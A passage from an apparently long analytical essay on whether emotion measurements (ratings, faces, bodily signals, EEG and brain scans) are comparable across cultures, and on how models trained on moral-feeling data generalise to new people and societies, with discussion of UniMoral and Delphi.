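Myyry and colleagues gave 758 students in Bulgaria, Estonia, Finland and Portugal a version of a standard test of guilt and shame. They note that the test's best indicators of guilt are questions about making amends, and that some researchers doubt whether these measure an emotion. In a society where everyone expects an apology and a replacement for a broken vase, people could score high on guilt without feeling any. The shame questions have a different bias, because they are mostly about feeling worthless and less about disgrace in front of others. A model trained on these scores could miss much of what shame involves in a village where reputation matters a lot.

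Using one language for everyone doesn't solve the problem either. Albert Costa and colleagues reported in 2014 that about a third of people who read the footbridge dilemma in a foreign language accepted pushing the man, compared with about a fifth of those who read it in their own. This may be because a foreign language dulls the emotional reaction. Sznycer and colleagues' Indian participants read their scenarios in English, which may have been a second language for many of them.

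### Habits of answering

People also differ in how they use rating scales. Some tend to agree regardless of the question, some favor the ends of the scale, and some stay near the middle. In 1995, Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson reported that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than students in North America, and that American students were the most likely to choose the extremes.

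A preference for the extremes changes the intercept and the loading together. On a scale from 1 to 7, a simple version is

score = 4 + k × (feeling − 4)

where k is above 1 for people who like the extremes and below 1 for people who avoid them. Suppose k is 1.25 in one group and 0.75 in another, and both feel distress of 6 at a beating and 2 at a rude remark. The first group reports 6.5 and 1.5, and the second reports 5.5 and 2.5. A researcher might conclude that the first group is more upset by violence and less upset by rudeness, when the two groups feel exactly the same.

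People may also judge their feelings against those of the people around them. A man from a hot-tempered family might call himself "slightly angry" when a stranger would call him furious. If people in every country rate themselves against their neighbours, their ratings hide some of the difference between countries.

Some feelings are also embarrassing to admit, and people admit more embarrassing things to a computer than to an interviewer. Haidt, Koller and Dias's participants had to tell an interviewer whether it would bother them to see a man have sex with a dead chicken. If poorer participants were more anxious than students to seem respectable, part of the class difference could have come from the interview. Nobody knows whether that happened, but an anonymous version of the study would help settle it.

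### What a face shows

Hibbard's plan to teach machines to recognise happiness in faces would avoid both translation and rating scales. But facial expressions follow display rules, the social norms about who may show which emotion and when. In the early 1970s, Wallace Friesen filmed Japanese and American students watching unpleasant films. The two groups made similar faces when they watched alone, but the Japanese students smiled more when an experimenter was present. The usual explanation is that they were hiding their disgust out of politeness, although critics have questioned this.

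On the basic-emotion view, each emotion has a typical facial expression, which display rules lead people to hide or exaggerate. Lisa Feldman Barrett's constructionist theory implies that the expression itself should vary. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a large review she led, examined the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. It concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary substantially between cultures, situations, and people in the same situation.

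"Emotional Expressions Reconsidered" gives three objections to reading emotions from faces. People don't reliably make the same face when they feel the same emotion. The same face can go with different emotions, or with none, as when someone scowls in concentration. And researchers haven't studied enough cultures and contexts to know how far their results apply.

A facial expression can be evidence of an emotion and still mislead. In an invented example, people are angry 10% of the time, and they scowl during 30% of their angry moments and 10% of their other moments. A scowl is then three times as likely when someone is angry, but only a quarter of scowls come from angry people, so a machine that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong three times out of four.

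By contrast, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues found similarities across cultures in a 2021 study. They used neural networks to identify 16 types of facial expression, and contexts such as weddings and sports matches, in 6 million online videos from 144 countries. Each expression tended to appear in particular contexts, and they estimated that these associations were 70% preserved across 12 regions of the world.

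Barrett and colleagues asked whether a face reveals what a particular person feels, while Cowen and colleagues asked whether similar faces appear in similar situations. Cowen and colleagues had no measure of what anyone in the videos felt, so a bride who smiles because her guests expect it counts the same in their data as one who is happy. Their expression network also learned from the judgements of English-speaking raters in India, so it sorted faces from around the world into those raters' categories. And people often perform for a camera, or upload only the videos they like. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that expressions are mostly arbitrary local customs.

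Keltner and Barrett's scientific disagreement is narrower than their public one. In an article for HuffPost, Keltner and a co-author accused Barrett of trying to undermine the science of universality. But Barrett and colleagues quote him and Daniel Cordaro, in a later paper, as writing that "there is no one-to-one correspondence" between a set of facial movements and every experience of an emotion. For a model builder, the important disagreement is over how to handle the variation in facial expressions. If display rules hide a typical face for each emotion, she could try to recover it by filming people alone or estimating how much each culture hides, but neither method can work if no typical face exists.

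Results from tests of whether people recognise emotions in faces also depend on the method. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* describes one study that found significant agreement about six expressions across 27 countries. Such tests have often used posed, exaggerated faces and a short list of emotion words, so people can get answers right by elimination. When researchers instead asked Himba people in Namibia to sort faces into piles without labels, their piles differed from Americans' piles. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, which reports two studies in northern Tanzania, also found little evidence of universal emotion perception.

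Professional actors make different faces when portraying the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* used photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. This is a problem for a model of moral feeling, because anger, disgust, guilt, shame and compassion aren't among them.

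Knowing the situation helps people interpret a facial expression. *Context Reconsidered* uses a close-up of a woman's face that takes on a new meaning when the reader learns that she is Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. A model builder who shows people moral scenarios knows what they are reacting to, so she has some context for every face. But if her interpretation comes mostly from the scenario, the face adds less information than it seems to.

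Researchers have a similar dispute about vocal sounds, though the evidence for shared meaning is fairly strong. In 2023 Jeffrey Brooks, Cowen and colleagues had about 4,000 people in China, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela imitate sighs, laughs, shrieks and similar sounds, and say what each one meant. They estimated that the meanings were 79% preserved across the five countries. This again measures what people think a sound means, which may differ from what the person making it feels.

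### Who labels the faces

People usually label the faces or voices that a machine learns from, and they have their own habits in reading emotion. Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess (2015), in *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, call such habits in reading faces "decoding rules". They expected people to be worse at recognising expressions that their own culture discourages.

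One study showed 1,135 participants in Germany, Israel, Greece and the United States photographs of an invented tea ceremony. Two people held the cup one way, then a third held it differently while the others looked angry, sad or neutral. In all four countries, participants took angry faces as the strongest sign that the third person had broken a rule. But Germans and Israelis saw more anger in the same faces than Greeks and Americans did. Training data labelled in Greece would therefore probably contain less anger than the same data labelled in Germany.

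Hareli and colleagues checked whether participants in some countries gave higher ratings for everything. They added up each participant's ratings of anger, sadness and indifference, and found that country explained only about 1% of the variation in the totals. A general habit of rating high or low therefore probably doesn't explain the differences between countries, except perhaps for Greece, which had the lowest totals. The check can't rule out a habit that raises one rating and lowers another. The samples also differed in more than culture, because the researchers recruited participants through a laboratory in Israel, a university database in Greece, a psychology department's Facebook page in Germany and a paid online service in the United States.

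These doubts have affected products and laws. Barrett and colleagues quote Microsoft's claim that its software detected emotions "cross-culturally and universally communicated" by particular expressions. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw the feature. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. The reasons given in the Act's preamble include limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same three problems Barrett and colleagues raised.

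### Pulse, breath and sweat

People have less control over their heart rate than over their faces, so bodily signals might seem more trustworthy. In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) tested whether each emotion has its own pattern in the autonomic nervous system, which regulates functions such as heart rate, breathing and sweating. They combined about 200 laboratory studies, which together included 8,443 people and 739 measured changes from a resting baseline.

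The body responds to emotion, but no single change was specific to one emotion. Brief rises in skin conductance averaged between 0.45 and 0.61 standard deviations for anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness, compared with 0.15 for neutral material. Breathing sped up by 0.47 standard deviations in happiness and 0.41 in sadness. The changes also varied a lot in size between studies of the same emotion, especially for anger and fear.

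An emotion could still have a distinctive combination of changes, so Siegel and colleagues trained a classifier on all the measures together. It assigned each of 241 cases to one of the five emotions or to the neutral category, and 31.5% of its answers were right. Since 75 of the cases were anger, guessing "anger" every time would have been right 31.1% of the time. The classifier identified only 4 of the 37 fear cases.

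This is strong evidence against simple bodily fingerprints, but more than half of the classifier's data were missing and the team had to estimate them. The team also used averages from each study instead of individual people's recordings, and a decoder that accounted for one person's usual patterns might do better. Defenders of fingerprints can also argue that laboratory films and insults are too weak to produce the full response. Still, the results fit how Moretto and colleagues used skin conductance in their study of brain damage. Skin conductance can show that a moral choice aroused someone, but not whether she felt anger, fear or guilt.

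Even the size of a bodily response may not be comparable between groups. Robert Levenson, Paul Ekman and colleagues had Americans, and later 46 Minangkabau men in West Sumatra, move their facial muscles into the expressions for five emotions. The heart-rate changes that Siegel and colleagues list for the two studies, as effect sizes where 0 means no change, were:

| Expression | Americans | Minangkabau men |
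|---|---|---|
| Fear | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| Anger | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| Sadness | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Happiness | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The emotions rank similarly in both groups, with disgust and happiness at the bottom, but the effects are much smaller among the Minangkabau. The Minangkabau men also mostly didn't report feeling the emotions, perhaps because they thought an emotion had to involve another person. They may simply have found the faces harder to make. In the equation's terms, their heart rates may have had a lower loading, or they may have had less feeling to measure, and a researcher can't tell which from heart rate alone.

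The same problem arises within one society. In the fear studies that Siegel and colleagues combined, students' heart rates barely changed on average, while other people's rose markedly. Students may be less frightened by experiments, or their bodies may respond less to the same fear. But the kind of sample explained very little of the overall variation, so replacing students with other people wouldn't make these measurements much more consistent.

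### What a brain scan can identify

Brain decoding has worked better than the autonomic classifier. In 2016 Heini Saarimäki and colleagues reported that a classifier could distinguish six emotions in brain scans better than chance, even in people whose scans it hadn't trained on. Meta-analyses haven't found a brain region that is specific to a single emotion, so the information seems to lie in patterns spread across many regions.

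A successful decoder shows that its emotion categories differ somewhere in the data, but not that every case of anger shares one pattern, since a classifier can combine many weak clues even if no one person shows all of them. It also can't identify a feeling its designers left out of its categories, such as *fago* on Ifaluk.

The labels used to train these decoders are a larger problem. Researchers take them either from what people say they feel or from what a film or story was supposed to make them feel. Using people's own reports brings back the reporting habits that the scanner was meant to avoid. Using the intended emotion assumes that the film or story affected everyone the same way, which is in doubt.

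Brain signals, like ratings, can differ between people in their baseline (the intercept) and in how much they change for the same change in feeling (the loading). Functional MRI measures changes in blood flow, which depend partly on age and the condition of the blood vessels. In Donoso's formula for learning from brain recordings, a person whose signal rises twice as much for the same satisfaction would have about twice as much influence in moving the system towards her preferences. Researchers can put each person's signal on a standard scale, but that also removes any real difference in how strongly people feel.

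### What the model learns, and how to check

Groups A and B both feel anger of 4, but a model trained on their ratings could not infer this. A pooled model with equal numbers from each group would predict a rating of 3.85 for everyone. A model conditioned on group would correctly predict ratings of 4.5 for group A and 3.2 for group B, and its designers might conclude that it had learned a cultural difference in anger, when it had actually learned a difference in how the two groups use the rating scale.

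Testing the model on new ratings from the same groups wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the same habits would shape those ratings too. The better the model had learned these habits, the more accurate it would look. If a city used the model to decide which of two neighbourhoods was angrier about a new rule, the city would keep choosing group A's.

The standard test is multigroup factor analysis. Researchers ask several questions about each emotion and fit one model to all the groups. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts too. If either constraint makes the model fit much worse, invariance has failed at that level. A common rule of thumb is to worry if the comparative fit index falls by more than 0.01. Many studies collect only a single rating of anger, which can't be tested this way.

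Suppose group A averages 5.0 for "annoyed", 4.5 for "angry" and 3.0 for "furious". If group B averages 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0, its scores are one point lower for every word except "furious", and the test may detect that the translation of "furious" is too weak. But if group B averages 4.0, 3.5 and 2.0, all three scores are one point lower. Group B might be less angry, or it might be more reserved about all three words. The test can't distinguish the two, so passing it doesn't rule out a difference in how the groups use the scale.

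Simpler evidence can sometimes suggest whether people in different countries understand questions the same way. Hareli and colleagues asked participants whether the tea drinker had broken conventions and whether he had broken social laws or norms. The two answers correlated at 0.88 to 0.90 in Germany, Israel and the United States, but at only 0.75 in Greece. The Greek participants may have seen more of a difference between the two questions, so an average of the answers might mean something slightly different there. Researchers can also give bilingual people both language versions of a questionnaire, or compare anonymous answers with interviews.

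Anchoring vignettes can detect a rating habit that affects every question. Researchers describe the same fictional people to all respondents, who rate them on the scale they use for themselves. When Gary King and colleagues tried this in 2004, people in China rated their own say in government higher than people in Mexico did, but comparison with their vignette ratings suggested that the Chinese respondents had less.

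In the example, suppose the vignettes describe one person with anger of 2 and another with anger of 6. Group A rates them 2.5 and 6.5, and group B rates them 1.6 and 4.8. A score from group B then converts to group A's scale like this:

converted score = 2.5 + (score − 1.6) × (6.5 − 2.5) / (4.8 − 1.6)

Group B's rating of 3.2 becomes 4.5, the same as group A's, so the false difference disappears.

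The method works only if both groups see the same amount of anger in the fictional people, which is hard to arrange. If a vignette describes what happened to someone, each group may interpret the event differently. If it says he slammed a door, each group may judge his anger by its own display rules, or norms for showing emotion. If it calls him "furious", the word may not translate exactly. Vignettes about everyday frustrations, such as a missed bus, are probably safer than ones about insults to a family's honour.

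A builder who can't establish scalar invariance could ask people which of two scenarios upsets them more and train on those choices. Those choices don't depend on anyone's intercept or loading, although they still depend on what "upsets" means in each language. The builder would lose the information about strength that a filter needs, because someone slightly irritated by both scenarios could make the same choice as someone who finds both unbearable.

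## Whether trained models work on new people and cultures

A model can look accurate on the group it was trained on because it has learned that group's rating habits, customs, or even which films they watched in the laboratory. To show that the model works for other people, its builder has to test it on people, societies and scenarios that were not in the training data.

Researchers have run many such tests on models that recognise emotion in general, usually from the brain activity of someone watching a film, but these models weren't trained on moral scenarios. The few tests described here that have moral content are about choices, verdicts or moral labels, not feelings.

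### What the builder holds back

In a random split, the builder holds back a random share of all the measurements from training and tests the model on them, so the same person can appear in both training and test. In EEG research this can make the test far too easy. If a researcher cuts each recording into four-second pieces and holds back a random fifth of them, a piece from the middle of a film has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training data. The model can then often succeed by matching the piece to its neighbour. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) cites research in which accuracy on one collection of recordings ranged from about 50% to 90% depending only on how the data were divided.

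Stricter tests leave all data from some people, societies or scenarios out of training. This can matter a lot. In the invented distress ratings used earlier, for example, the scenario accounted for 30% of the variation and the group for another 13%.

| What the builder holds back | What the model can still have learned | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random ratings | The scenario, the group and the person | 0.89 |
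| Whole people | The scenario and how the person's group reacts to it | 0.66 |
| Whole societies | How other societies react to the scenario | 0.55 |
| Whole societies and scenarios | How other societies react to similar scenarios | 0.55 at most |

(The 0.89 assumes that people rated everything twice, so that one rating could be in training and the other in the test.)

Two papers could therefore report very different scores for equally good models. A high score on new people shows that a model can serve other people from the population it was trained on. Only a test on new societies bears directly on whether one model can serve everyone. Even that test is weak if it reuses scenarios from training, because a model could pass by memorizing the average reaction to each one, which would be useless for new scenarios.

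### New people, old films

Much of the EEG research uses SEED, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University dataset in which 15 people watched 15 Chinese film clips that the researchers had chosen as positive, neutral or negative. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and models tested on people they weren't trained on reportedly do much better. KeAi's *Mixture-of-experts framework improves cross-subject EEG emotion recognition*, a publisher's news item, gives 79.5% for one system. *Cross-domain EEG-based Emotion Recognition with Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports 88.7% for another, with more than 98% for one participant and noticeably less for some others. On SEED-IV, which has four emotions, the two systems reached 59.1% and 73.5%. Xu and Plataniotis mention a third system with 97.7% on SEED.

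These figures may overstate how well one model can serve everyone, because the new person in the test watches the same clips as the people in training. Each clip has a fixed emotion label, so a model could predict the right label by identifying the clip from the brain signal, without detecting the person's emotion.

Xu and Plataniotis checked whether this happens in three published decoders. Using the decoders' internal representations, a simple classifier identified which clip someone was watching 6 to 15 times as often as chance. They then held back clips as well as people from training. To keep the comparison fair, they trained each decoder's classifier on the same reduced set of clips in both conditions and changed only whether the test clips came from that set.

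One of their tests used FACED, a collection with 123 people, and asked only whether an emotion was positive or negative. The last column of the table gives the results after Xu and Plataniotis shuffled the training labels, so that there was nothing real to learn:

| Decoder | New people, old clips | New people, new clips | New people, new clips, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
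| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

Shuffled labels should give about 50%, but they gave more because each decoder's published procedure keeps whichever stage of training did best on the test data. On new clips, CLISA and DAEST did about as well with shuffled labels as with real ones, so they seem to have learned almost nothing that helped there. DAEST was the best of the three on old clips but much worse than MSHCL on new ones, so a builder who chose by the usual test would have picked the wrong decoder for new clips.

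Xu and Plataniotis corrected for the bias that the shuffled labels revealed, and found that the decoders scored between 2 and 44 percentage points lower on new clips across three sets of labels. They consider these drops lower bounds because an earlier training stage had already used all the clips.

The fixed labels also hide differences between viewers, because they mark everyone who watches a sad film as sad, even someone who laughed through it. In the reaction equation, such a label contains only the shared scenario effect S, without the group and person effects. Even perfect accuracy on these data therefore can't show that people feel alike, or that one model can serve everyone.

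Some researchers train a model on one collection of recordings and test it on another. *Attention-Based Transfer Enhancement Network for Cross-Corpus EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports accuracies from 68.0% to 81.7% for transfers among SEED, SEED-IV and a third collection, SEED-V. All three come from the same research tradition, so this is still a fairly easy test. *Graph Learning for Cross-Subject, Cross-Population EEG Emotion Decoding* (2026) found lower accuracy when a model was trained on healthy people and tested on people with depression than when it was trained and tested within one population.

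### Chinese, German and French viewers

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying similarities and differences in emotion recognition with EEG and eye movements*, compared three designs directly. They recorded 12 Chinese, 8 German and 8 French students watching positive, neutral and negative clips. In the same-person test, a model trained on the early clips of a session and predicted the later ones. In the new-person test, it trained on everyone else from the same country. The best results with a single kind of signal were:

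| Signal and test | Chinese | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, same person | 86.5% | 70.9% | 67.5% |
| EEG, new person | 82.8% | 65.9% | 64.2% |
| Eye movements, same person | 77.5% | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| Eye movements, new person | 80.3% | 84.3% | 79.9% |

With EEG, the models scored three to five points lower on new people than on people they had trained on. With eye movements, they scored higher on new people, by 15 points for the French. But the two tests differed in more than the person. The same-person test used new clips, while the new-person test used clips that everyone else had watched. Pupils respond to the brightness of the screen, so eye movements may make a clip especially easy to recognise. The new-person models also had more training data. Both differences favour the new-person test, so the small drop for EEG probably understates how much worse the models do when only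 the person changes.

In the third design, a model was trained on data from one culture and tested on the other two. Liu and colleagues found an in-group advantage, meaning that EEG models worked better within a culture than across cultures. German and French viewers' brain patterns were more similar to each other than to those of Chinese viewers. Models trained on European recordings worked fairly well on Chinese ones, but models trained on Chinese recordings worked poorly on European ones. This may be because the Chinese recordings were easier to classify, as they were in both EEG tests within a culture.

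The in-group advantage may come partly from the films. The Chinese students watched Chinese clips, the Germans watched clips in English, and the French watched a different selection from the same library as the Germans. Testing a model on another culture therefore meant testing it on new clips as well as new people. Xu and Plataniotis found that new clips alone lowered two decoders' scores by about 12 points on SEED. But all the participants were students at one university in Shanghai, which may have made the cultural differences look smaller than they are.

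Liu and colleagues also used only the recordings in which a viewer reported the intended emotion at a strength of at least 3 out of 5. This makes sense for learning what sadness looks like in a brain signal, but it excludes anyone who reacted differently to the film. Their study therefore tests whether people who feel the same have similar signals. The excluded viewers would be at least as interesting to study for a learned affect model.

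Douglas, Oosterhuis and Valderrama (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Demographic Factors on Subject-Independent EEG-Based Emotion Recognition Approaches*, tested whether a model recognizes emotions better when given each person's age, sex and nationality. They used data from 31 people in the same family of Chinese, French and German recordings, holding out each person in turn. Average accuracy rose by 2.0 points, but the individual results were mixed, with accuracy rising for 15 people, falling for 15 and staying the same for one. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The 7.3-point gain for positive emotions is outside its own confidence interval of 0.9 to 5.9.

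Leaving out nationality reduced accuracy by 0.9 points, more than leaving out age or sex. Douglas and colleagues take this as a sign that culture affects how people process emotion. But each nationality had its own set of clips, so a person's nationality also identified which clips they had seen. All three nationalities were also in the training data, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would work for people from other countries, such as Nigeria or Peru.

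The in-group advantage also appears outside brain signals. Reviewing earlier research on faces, voices, words and posture, Liu and colleagues report that emotion recognition systems worked to some extent across cultures but did better within the culture they trained on. Human judges show the same pattern. For faces and voices, some of this advantage could come from differences between the people who label the data. Suppose German raters label 40 of 100 faces as angry, and Greek raters agree about only 30 of those 40 and call no others angry. A model that copies the German raters perfectly would be 100% accurate against the German labels and 90% accurate against the Greek labels for the same faces.

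### Brain scans of people reading moral scenarios

Karpov and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, tested whether brain scans of people judging moral stories could improve a language model. The scans came from an older experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people read short stories about harmful or impure acts, some of them accidental, and rated each from 1 to 4. Karpov and colleagues trained four small language models to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions from a story's text. They also trained the models on ETHICS, a collection of everyday moral questions with agreed answers, and compared them with models trained on ETHICS alone.

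Training on the scans didn't reliably help. On the standard ETHICS test, three of the four models had lower average accuracy with the scans than without them. The fourth averaged 62.5% with scans and 59.9% without, but its accuracy varied by 10 points or more from run to run, so the gain could easily be chance. The scans also didn't make the models significantly better at predicting brain activity. Karpov and colleagues call their attempt inconclusive.

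Even a clear gain would have been hard to interpret, because the team never tested whether the participants' button-press ratings of the stories would have helped as much as the scans. The experiment is mildly discouraging for Donoso's proposal to add a brain signal to the reward, since it is the closest thing to a trial of that idea with moral content. But the largest model had under a billion parameters, the scanner took one image every two seconds, and nobody used the signal as a reward.

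The experiment also provides little evidence about whether a model trained on some people works on others. ETHICS measures how well a model agrees with a set of verdicts, not how well it predicts anyone's feelings. The team left out the scans of autistic participants and reported no results for new cultures.

### The same dilemmas in six languages

UniMoral comes closer to what a builder would need. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (Kumar and Jurgens, 2025) introduced this collection of dilemmas with answers from speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For each of 488 dilemmas, three people in each language chose between two actions. For 194 of the dilemmas, they also explained their choice, rated what had influenced it and named any emotion that had played a part. Everyone filled in questionnaires about their moral and cultural values and wrote a short description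 of themselves.

The collection has some serious limits. A language model wrote many of the dilemmas as variations on 16 scenarios from established psychological tests, such as the story of a man who considers stealing a drug for his dying wife, and reworded the rest from Reddit posts. Kumar and Jurgens then used a model to translate the English into the other five languages and checked the translations by hand, but errors seem to have survived. In one example from the paper, a policeman must decide whether to arrest his cousin on weak evidence. The second option in English is to hold off and investigate further, and it includes the risks of doing so. The Chinese version gives some of the risks but leaves out the action.

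Three people are also too few to show what speakers of a language generally think. If 60% of Hindi speakers would choose the first action, a majority of three randomly chosen speakers would still choose the second about 35% of the time.

Kumar and Jurgens gave three language models one kind of information about a person and asked them to predict her choice. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure of accuracy that takes both kinds of error into account, on which random guessing gets about 50. Averaged over the six languages, their results were:

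| Model | Self-description | Moral values | Cultural values | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 56.8 | 57.9 | 57.7 | 57.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.6 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.1 | 53.1 | 49.8 | 50.8 |

Individual scores ranged from 44 to 66. Overall, Kumar and Jurgens found that these predictions were not significantly better than chance. They still conclude that information about a person's values and background greatly improves performance. The experiment can't support that for predicting choices, because it never tested the models on the dilemma alone. Llama's score of 63.6 might come from what people wrote about themselves, or Llama might have scored nearly as well without that information by predicting that most people would report a plagiarist.

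Cultural values were slightly less useful on average than moral values or self-descriptions. That is unsurprising, because the psychologist Geert Hofstede designed the cultural questionnaire to compare countries, not individuals. The past decisions may have helped so little because the models were given so few. The prompt that Kumar and Jurgens print for a related task contains only one.

The averages also differed by language, from 59.5 in Spanish and 58.1 in English down to 53.0 in Arabic and 52.0 in Hindi. This gap is not a reliable measure of cultural distance, because the models were probably trained on far less Arabic and Hindi, some translations may be worse than others, and Hindi speakers may have disagreed with each other more. The models were small even when the study appeared, so a current model might do much better in all six languages.

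None of the models was trained on UniMoral, so the study doesn't test whether training in five languages would carry over to the sixth. The study also didn't have models predict the emotions that people reported. Other researchers now use UniMoral as training material. *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (2026) merges it with ETHICS and a third collection, and uses generators to fill in missing labels. A model trained on the merged dataset would learn partly from people's answers and partly from another system's predictions.

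### What a few examples can fix

Facts about a person have made at most a modest difference in these tests. Her own reactions should be more useful, and the invented distress ratings give an idea of how much. Suppose a model already knows the scenario and how her group reacts to it, which explains 43% of the variation. It then sees k of her ratings and uses partial pooling to estimate how much more upset she tends to be than others in her group. The variance of this tendency is 12, and everything else that makes one of her ratings unusual has a variance of 45, so the model can recover a fraction of the 12 equal to

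12 / (12 + 45/k)

The fraction is 21% with one rating, 68% with eight and 84% with 20. The share of variation the model can explain rises from 43% to about 51% with eight ratings and 53% with 20. After that there is little left to gain, because knowing her general tendency can never take the model past 55%. To explain more, the model would have to learn how she reacts to particular kinds of scenario, and a handful of ratings is unlikely to cover many kinds.

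The same applies to a new society. A model might learn from Indian participants' ratings of ten scenarios that Indians report more shame than Americans about breaches of family etiquette. It wouldn't learn that they report much less shame than Americans at telling a brother his daughter should whiten her skin, unless one of the ten was similar. So adaptation should correct the overall strength of the predicted emotions fairly quickly, but their ranking across scenarios much more slowly.

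Some evidence suggests that learning from individuals works. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) added a small layer for each annotator to a language model that labels the moral values in texts. Two versions of this model predicted individual annotators' labels better than the same model without these layers. But each layer has to be trained on its annotator's labels, so the test used new texts but only annotators already in the training data. The models that Kim and colleagues built from eight answers, and Wojtowicz and colleagues from 20, predicted people's choices rather than their feelings.

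*FACE* (2025) describes an adapter that adjusts a shared EEG model to a new person using a few recordings. *Differentiable Logic Gate Networks for Low-Latency EEG Classification on Edge Devices* (2026) tests only on people whose data was also used in training, on the grounds that a headset could collect some data from its owner before use. That seems reasonable for a headset, but it would be harder to ask everyone who might read a newspaper to rate twenty dilemmas before a filter could predict what would upset them.

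### The same scenarios in forty societies

None of these tests involved giving the same moral scenarios to people in many societies, recording what they felt, and then testing a model on societies left out of its training. The nearest result comes from psychology, where Sznycer and colleagues compared feelings in each small community with opinion in the others. They were in effect predicting a new society's feelings from foreign data, and this worked much better for shame than for pride. But they trained no model, predicted group averages, and used the same scenarios everywhere.

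Several existing collections have part of what a fuller test needs:

| Collection | Societies | Scenarios | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andersson and colleagues | 56 | 5 | Too few scenarios to hold any out, and all of them mild |
| Sznycer and colleagues, shame | 15 | 12 | One emotion |
| Moral Machine | 233 countries and territories | Millions of variations on one dilemma | Choices only |
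| UniMoral | 6 languages | 488 | Three people per scenario in each language |

A better study might use 40 societies and 200 scenarios. If 125 people in each society rated 40 scenarios each, every scenario would have 25 raters in every society. That takes 5,000 participants, less than a third of the number in the 56-society study, and they should include people who aren't students. Each participant would rate several emotions, give a separate moral verdict, and repeat some ratings a week or two later so that researchers could estimate the noise. Participants would also say which of two scenarios upset them more, in case the ratings lack measurement invariance.

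The researchers would then hold out each society in turn, along with a share of the scenarios. They should hold out its close neighbours too, since predicting Norway from data that include Sweden is not much of a test. For comparison, they would train a second model on the same amount of data, but with some other people from the held-out society included. A third would be the first model after adapting to a few local people. The result of most interest is

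share of the gap closed = (adapted − pooled) / (local − pooled)

where each term is a model's correlation with the ratings of people it hasn't seen. If the pooled model scored 0.50, the one that included local people 0.62 and the adapted one 0.59, adaptation would have closed 75% of the gap.

The number of societies matters more here than the number of people. If the gap between the pooled and local models varies between societies with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average gap over 40 societies has a standard error of about 0.016. With three nationalities, as in the EEG studies, the standard error is 0.058, so a typical gap of 0.10 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

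The study could also test the universalist and constructionist views against each other. The researchers would give another version of the pooled model local appraisals of each scenario, such as how unfair people there consider the act and how badly they would think of someone who did it. This should close most of the gap if people everywhere turn the same appraisals into the same feelings, but much of the gap should remain if culture shapes that step as well. The researchers would have to choose the appraisals in advance.

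The hardest part would probably be writing the scenarios. If they were all first written in English, the study would mostly measure how people around the world react to English speakers' worries. Instead, each of the 40 societies could contribute five of the 200 scenarios. Holding out a society would then also mean leaving its five scenarios out of training, so the model would have to predict how people feel about dilemmas from their own society that it had never seen.

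## How a model carries its training group's values into wide use

Developers usually release a model long before anyone has tested it in forty societies. They train it on responses from people who are easy to recruit, and people who react quite differently may then use it. The training group's values can spread this way even if nobody intends it.

The best-documented example is Delphi, which predicts moral verdicts. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements, and put a demonstration online (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). Anyone could type in "helping a friend spread fake news" and get the answer "It's bad". Delphi's raters gave verdicts instead of reporting feelings, so it isn't a learned affect model, but building one would involve much the same steps.

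### From recruitment to release

Suppose a model builder wants to predict how people feel, on a scale from −10 (very upset) to +10 (very pleased), about a man who moves his widowed mother into a care home. Group A's ratings average −4 and group B's average +1. The builder recruits raters through a website, and 80% of those who sign up belong to group A.

Delphi's raters came from a similar source. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, describes them as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. The team took the judgements from existing datasets, so they could report only the details about raters that earlier researchers had published. They also reworded many judgements to create extra training examples, which helps a model cope with different phrasing but means that 1.7 million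 overstates the number of separate opinions.

The choice of scenarios can hide a disagreement between groups. The Norm Bank's topics include Tinder, roommates and Christmas music in November, and one of its sources contains only situations that the team calls unambiguous. If groups A and B agree about 95 of every 100 scenarios in a collection, a model that always gives A's answer will be right for B 95% of the time. That high score hides the model's errors on the other five, which may be the scenarios where the people in B most want help.

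The builder then has to combine ratings that disagree. If she fits the model by least squares, it predicts the number m that minimises

0.8 × (m + 4)² + 0.2 × (m − 1)²

(The spread of ratings within each group adds a constant, which doesn't affect the answer.) The best m is the average of all the ratings, −3.0. It is off by 1 point for group A and by 4 points for group B.

Squaring the errors gives group B some protection, because it makes one large error count for more than several small ones. A builder who minimises the absolute error instead gets the median, which is closer to group A. If she reduces each scenario to a majority label, "upsetting" or "not upsetting", group B's answer disappears altogether:

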